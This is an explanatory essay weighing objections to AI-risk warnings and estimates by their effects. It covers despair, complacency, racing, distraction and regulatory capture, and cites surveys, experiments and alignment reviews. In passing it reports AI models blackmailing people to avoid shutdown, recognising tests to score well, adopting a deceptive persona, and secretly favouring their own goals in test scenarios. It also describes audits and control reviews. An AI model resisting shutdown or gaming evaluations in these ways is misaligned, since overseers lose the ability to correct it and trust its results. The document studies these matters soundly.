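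Chollet objected to the belief's effects, but he also disputed its truth. He had heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. Others had stopped saving because they expected AI to make everyone rich by then. He thought both groups were wrong because the AI of the day lacked intelligence and generality. That reason was at least relevant to whether their predictions were true, although AI has since become far more capable.

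Of the two harms in these reports, failing to save for retirement is a mistake only if the belief is false, since a person who will be dead in 15 years loses nothing by not saving. Anyone who cites the lost savings as a reason to reject the belief has already assumed that it is false. The other harm, insomnia, is bad for the believer whether or not the belief is true, so it is a reason to seek help or to read less about AI.

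The argument also has a political version. One reader of a 2026 LessWrong essay compared humanity's position with that of Native Americans facing European settlers. The essayist agreed that AI is dangerous but answered that the comparison is false because people are building AI and can still steer it, and added that defeatist language can weaken the public pressure that leads to regulation. The first reply is about a fact, whether anything can be done, while the second is about the framing.

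A high risk of AI doom doesn't imply that effort is useless, and despair makes sense only if it is. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a post about the state of AI safety, concludes that doom hasn't become both likely and outside the safety community's control. Someone who thinks hard work could lower the risk from 80 percent to 70 has more reason to work than someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent whatever anyone does.

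### Optimism and complacency

Optimists face the opposite accusation, that their estimates will make people careless. This assumes that pessimism lowers the risk, while the despair argument assumes that pessimism raises it, and each assumption may be true of different people.

An early target was "AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, partly because developers can read and alter everything inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) was much more pessimistic, but he welcomed the essay as a serious contribution and disputed particular points.

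A second response, *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, contains two replies that are easy to confuse. One is that humanity's first scientific theories have rarely survived a hard test, which is evidence that optimistic theories about AI will fail too. The other is that "unfortunately you die if you get it wrong", with no chance to retrain the system and try again. This is a reason to demand a lot of evidence before relying on such a theory, but it doesn't make the theory less likely to be true.

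Optimism sometimes reduces effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 overview of the debate, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December 2025. He saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he thought current methods would be enough. As with the retirement savings, the accusation of complacency holds only if he is wrong about current methods, which is the question at issue. If he is right, he sensibly moved on to something more useful.

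The worry about complacency is more serious when an optimistic forecast assumes that people will keep working to reduce the risk. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Transformer reports that he puts the existential risk from misalignment at about 7 percent if there were political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. A government that read this as "the risk is 7 percent" and cut its safety budget would remove a condition the estimate depends on.

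In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If alignment researchers relaxed on hearing this, they would not make his forecast wrong, because he already assumed they would achieve nothing more. Complacency could still do damage in other ways, for example if companies dropped safeguards they already use.

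### What the evidence on alignment supports

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argue about the evidence itself. Both lead alignment teams at Anthropic, and they agree more than one might expect from a pessimist and an optimist. They think current models are fairly well aligned and that the hard part will come when AI does work people can no longer understand and check.

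Hubinger revisits three ways training might produce a dangerous model. In early 2024 he estimated how likely each was to cause a catastrophe, and he asks what researchers have learned about them since.

The first was that a model might become dangerous just from learning to predict huge amounts of text. He had put the chance of this at 5–10 percent. Much larger models had since been trained this way without becoming agents with goals of their own, so he lowered his estimate to 1–5 percent. The second was that later training, which rewards a model for successful results, might bring out a malicious character (10–15 percent). This had happened, but only in forms that were easy to catch, such as when models wrote out their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. The third was that training on long tasks such as running a company would reward models for gathering money and power (20–25 percent).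 Developers had done little such training by late 2025, so the good behavior of existing models was weak evidence about its effects.

Hubinger lowers his probability only where the evidence bears on the danger, which is how good news should change an estimate. One reader thought he should have lowered it further, since today's models already show that intelligence need not involve ruthlessly pursuing a goal. That objection may be too optimistic, but it still concerns the evidence.

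Leike's optimism rests mainly on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a lot on these audits between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data also almost eliminated one kind of misbehavior, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

A model could also score well by recognizing the test. Leike answers that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 alert to being tested. The model then became less alert and behaved better. Cotra (2026) is less reassured by such scores in general. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in September after a wave of incidents of AI misbehavior, she said it was hard to tell whether companies had simply trained their models to do well on the benchmarks.

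Leike and Hubinger differ most clearly over what remains to be done. Leike argues that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, which they can still check, and it can do the rest. Hubinger calls this a very good plan, but he thinks people must also work on the hard problems, because there may be too little time to leave everything to the end. Leike's optimism is compatible with his warning against relaxing: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

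### METR's review of a reassuring claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued in detail that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Among other things, it claimed that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely. It also listed ways it might be wrong, including that models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believed.

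In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

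The reviewers thus accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. A reader who learned only that METR agreed would miss the more useful finding that when risk is low because models are limited, it may rise as they improve. This assessment does not depend on whether calling the risk "low" will make people careless.

METR made a similar distinction about the risk that AI will speed up its own development by automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from that July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

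### What high stakes justify

People who call optimism complacent often have a good practical argument available, which is that an inexpensive precaution against a disaster can be worth taking even if the disaster is unlikely. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would certainly prevent a loss of $100. On average, it saves more than it costs if the probability of the loss is above 1 percent. If it would prevent only half of such losses, the threshold is 2 percent.

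Many people who disagree about AI can therefore agree about what to do. Belrose and Pope's 1 percent is right at the first threshold, and Dalrymple's 5–8 percent and Amodei's 25 percent are well above it, although Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. If the precaution cost 10 instead of 1, the threshold would be 10 percent. Amodei's figure would then support the precaution and Dalrymple's would not, so the decision would depend on which estimate was closer to the truth.

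High stakes can justify acting on a lower probability, but they don't make the outcome more likely. Someone who also raises their probability estimate because the stakes are high counts the stakes twice. If the risk is 5 percent, it makes sense to give up as much as 5 percent of what is at stake to prevent the loss. A person who raises the estimate to 25 percent because extinction would be so terrible would give up as much as 25 percent. Someone can make the same mistake in the other direction by lowering an estimate because the precautions would be expensive.

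### Whether alarming messages demotivate people

There is little direct evidence on whether believing in a high risk from AI makes people give up. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Other readers of "Death with Dignity" said the prospect of dying soon made them want to work harder.

*From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This ranking can help a campaigner choose a slogan, but a message can come last and still move people more than no message would. One explanation in the paper for the poor result is that people avoid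 thinking about death, and another is that they don't connect extinction with their own lives. If so, the existential risk message fails to engage people, which is different from driving them to despair.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which tested eleven interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message of doom and gloom increased people's willingness to share information about climate change by about 12 percent, more than any other intervention. But it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that earned donations for planting trees. If AI is similar, frightening people may get them to spread the warning while making them less willing to do slow, dull work on the problem. However, the experiment measured the effects of a single message over a few minutes, and alignment researchers live with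 their estimates for years.

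## Objecting to AI risk talk because of its effects

Early in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of AGI and might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that he cried at night after OpenAI was founded, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an article on an Indian blog, suggests that Altman may have been trolling him. Even if he was joking, Altman made a causal claim. Warnings that AI could overpower humanity also draw attention to how powerful it could be, and some people who hear them decide to build it.

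Other critics say that the warnings cause panic, draw attention away from present harms, or even teach AI models to misbehave. If these critics are right, people who think AI is dangerous may have reason to say so differently or not at all, but they have no reason to think it less dangerous. As in Taylor's dialogue about the charity, it helps to ask whether the harms these critics predict would still occur if the warnings were true.

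### Racing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, turns Altman's point into an accusation in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026). He thinks that people who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. He says they gave AI companies free publicity and, because they seemed independent of those companies, helped convince the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that their claims "whet Hegseth's appetite". Amodei had refused to let Pete Hegseth's Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Hegseth then got a contract from OpenAI that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes.

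Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's aggression. He is right to be cautious, because a defense department can want surveillance and drones without believing anything about AGI. Marcus also thinks the United States and China will both have their own language models whatever happens, which limits how much the warnings could have changed that race.

A remark by Vice President JD Vance is better evidence. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, and an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if something like that began to happen. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, quotes the exchange in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Some of Soares's friends thought it showed that Vance was intent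 on racing, while Soares was pleased that Vance was thinking about the danger at all, and both readings seem fair.

Warnings can also lead to restraint. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

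This may not help much. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls for a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

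Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days before using each new model for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

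It is very hard to say whether the warnings sped AI up overall, because nobody can rerun the past twenty years without them. People might have founded the same companies for money or out of scientific ambition. The restraint might also have come without the warnings, since Ortutay reports that pressure to slow down grew after AI models appeared to evade human instructions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the speed of recent progress as one of two things that changed his mind. He also says there that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, so his view of the dangers has led Anthropic both to build AI and to slow down. If the warnings brought dangerous AI forward by a year, one company's six-week delay would recover at most little more than a tenth of that time.

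The racing objection passes the test from Taylor's dialogue, because a race toward AGI would do more harm if the warnings were true. It is therefore a serious reason to word those warnings carefully. Telling a government that AGI is two years away and will decide who rules the world encourages it to hurry, whereas it would have much less reason to race if it were told that nobody, including whoever builds AGI first, could control the system.

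Marcus separately objects that the forecasts of imminent AGI were wrong. In 2025 he supported this with a list of things language models did badly, such as counting letters and sticking to legal chess moves. The list was at least evidence about the forecasts, though AI has advanced a great deal since he compiled it.

### Panic and plain speaking

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, accuses AI companies of "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies* (2026), he responds to an Anthropic report about AI that improves itself beyond human control. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He says such publicity damages the mental health of tens of millions of people, but gives no data for that figure.

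Newport then argues that if the companies believe their products could destroy the economy or the species, they should stop, and do all they can to stop their rivals. If they don't believe it, he argues, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

Neither half of the dilemma bears on whether the danger is real. The imaginary Ford is outrageous because it keeps selling the trucks. If the trucks might catch fire, drivers would want to know, and a Ford that said nothing would be worse. One of Newport's readers pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew of grave risks in the 1970s and worked hard to conceal them. The dilemma also leaves out the reason the AI companies give for continuing, which is that someone more reckless would take their place. That reason may be self-serving, but a person could sincerely believe it.

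Newport does make one claim that would answer the warnings: companies can build very useful AI products without moving toward catastrophe. His only support for it in the post is his standing as a computer scientist.

A more serious fear is that talk of extinction could provoke violence, since someone convinced that a company is about to kill everyone might think it justified to attack its staff. If an attacker cited the warnings, that would be some evidence for this fear, but it would be hard to know whether the same person would otherwise have attacked for another cause. Almost no one who hears the warnings attacks anyone. If the warnings did lead to violence, the people who give them would have a strong reason to condemn it and to direct their listeners toward lawful action.

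Soares worries more about people saying too little. He urges those who think AI may kill everyone to say so plainly, even in politics, and much of his case is itself an argument from consequences. He describes a dinner where he encouraged the guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The most serious danger they raised was that AI might help Iranians build nuclear weapons. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, starting in perhaps three years.

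His other evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Praising a book is easier than voting for a law, though, and Soares admits that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment.

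A California bill, SB 1047, shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. It would have required AI companies, roughly, to file annual safety reports, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares thought it was already too mild. He reasoned that nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports, so politicians took the bill for an attempt to regulate a normal industry. He concedes that the veto was consistent with both views. The book's endorsements later moved the friend slightly toward Soares's view, but the friend noted that candor working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023. AI had improved by then, which may have made politicians more willing to listen.

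In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, LessWrong readers debated its advice. One agreed that people should speak without embarrassment, but pointed out that they could say the threat is real and society should do more about it, without saying that everyone will die. Another warned that listeners have learned to ignore anyone who says that a tiny chance of a huge disaster deserves their attention. Soares answered that people who think the danger is substantial shouldn't call it tiny. A third reader found it annoying when speakers treat a contested claim as obvious, and Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

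Existential risk messages did poorly in *From catastrophic to concrete*, which suggests the opposite, but that paper tested them on the general public. Soares's evidence comes from officials and prominent people, so both could be right about their own audiences.

### Warnings as training data

Some of the text that language models learn from predicts that AI will deceive people and seize power. In 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a model might learn from such text how AI is expected to behave and then behave that way, which would make the predictions self-fulfilling.

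Turner thinks the mechanism is probably real but called it "pretty hypothetical" in an interview for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Two of the article's examples illustrate it. In the first, researchers trained a model on statements that the company Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When told it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German. The second happened by accident during the training of Claude 4, when Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training text included transcripts from Anthropic's own research on deception.

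In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study. They trained four small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

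The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

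| Training text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples did modest harm, and only in the situations they described, while the good examples helped a great deal everywhere. The best evidence for Turner's hypothesis is the improvement from removing discussion of AI. But the filter removed about 9 percent of the main training data, including neutral and favorable discussion, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the warnings.

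Developers also train a model further before releasing it, to make it helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did this to all four models, the one with the bad examples chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to correct later, although the harm lasted in some versions that got the bad examples late in training. The model with the good examples kept its advantage. It chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text, when both were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. These were small models, trained once each, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

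The AI Futures Project has an obvious stake in this, having written a widely read story about AI taking over. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that one more story adds very little to what has already been written, and that later training shapes a model's values more than the text it starts from. If the problem turns out to be serious, the group thinks companies should clean their training data, since nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing the subject.

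The drop-in-the-ocean argument applies to any single essay but not to the whole literature of warnings. The advice about data is sounder, and the experiment supports it. Adding good examples worked much better than removing talk of AI, and many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful option before rejecting it. A developer could therefore leave the warnings in the data and still get a better-behaved model.

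Anyone who makes this objection also concedes a point to the people giving the warnings, because if stories on the internet can turn a model against its developers, the developers have poor control over what they are making.

### Distraction

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the complaint more sharply, accusing wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also mentions the misinformation that people in Kenya already face.

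Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings have this effect on public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were, and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

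The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

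In the second study, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. This effect did not appear in the larger third study. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which show no consistent sign of distraction.

Years of warnings may also affect budgets and legislative time quite differently from how reading five headlines affects a volunteer's opinions. It is mildly reassuring that present harms still received attention in 2023, when warnings of extinction first became prominent. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.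 Google searches for "algorithmic bias" rose too. But three of the four roundtables on risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit covered subjects related to existential risk. Interest in all aspects of AI was also growing, so present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings.

Even if the warnings do take some attention away from present harms, someone who thinks extinction is likely will consider that attention well spent. Anyone who calls it a distraction has already judged the risk to be small or too speculative to bother with, so this objection, unlike the one about racing, mostly fails the test from Taylor's dialogue.

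### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics often suspect that AI companies issue warnings because they gain from them. Marcus thinks the warnings made the companies "far more powerful than they deserve to be". In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The timing of the training delay also invites suspicion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic went public on November 19 after raising $81 billion, announced the delay eleven days later, and saw its shares jump.

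A rise in the share price doesn't show why Anthropic chose to wait. If the critics are right about the motive, Amodei's word is weaker evidence, and someone who believed in the danger only because of it should return to what they would have thought otherwise, but they have no reason to become more sceptical than that. Soares gives a more alarming warning and doesn't sell AI, although he did have a book to sell. AI companies also profit when customers believe that their products are safe, so anyone who discounts their warnings because of the profit motive should discount their reassurances too.

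The charge of regulatory capture, that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, also includes a claim about effects. Vance said that AI regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have" and make it harder for newcomers to innovate. This could happen even if everyone who supported the rules was sincere. Amodei wants mandatory testing of commercial models and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. If complying with such rules cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

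That is a reason to exempt small developers or to pay for the tests with public money. Amodei also wants the government to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, a rule that would probably affect the largest companies first. Whether such rules are worth having depends partly on how dangerous AI is, and neither the critics' account of who profits nor Vance's prediction about start-ups helps estimate that danger. Newport thinks a company that believed its own warnings would shut down. Shutting down would prove that its leaders were sincere, but they could still be wrong about the risk.
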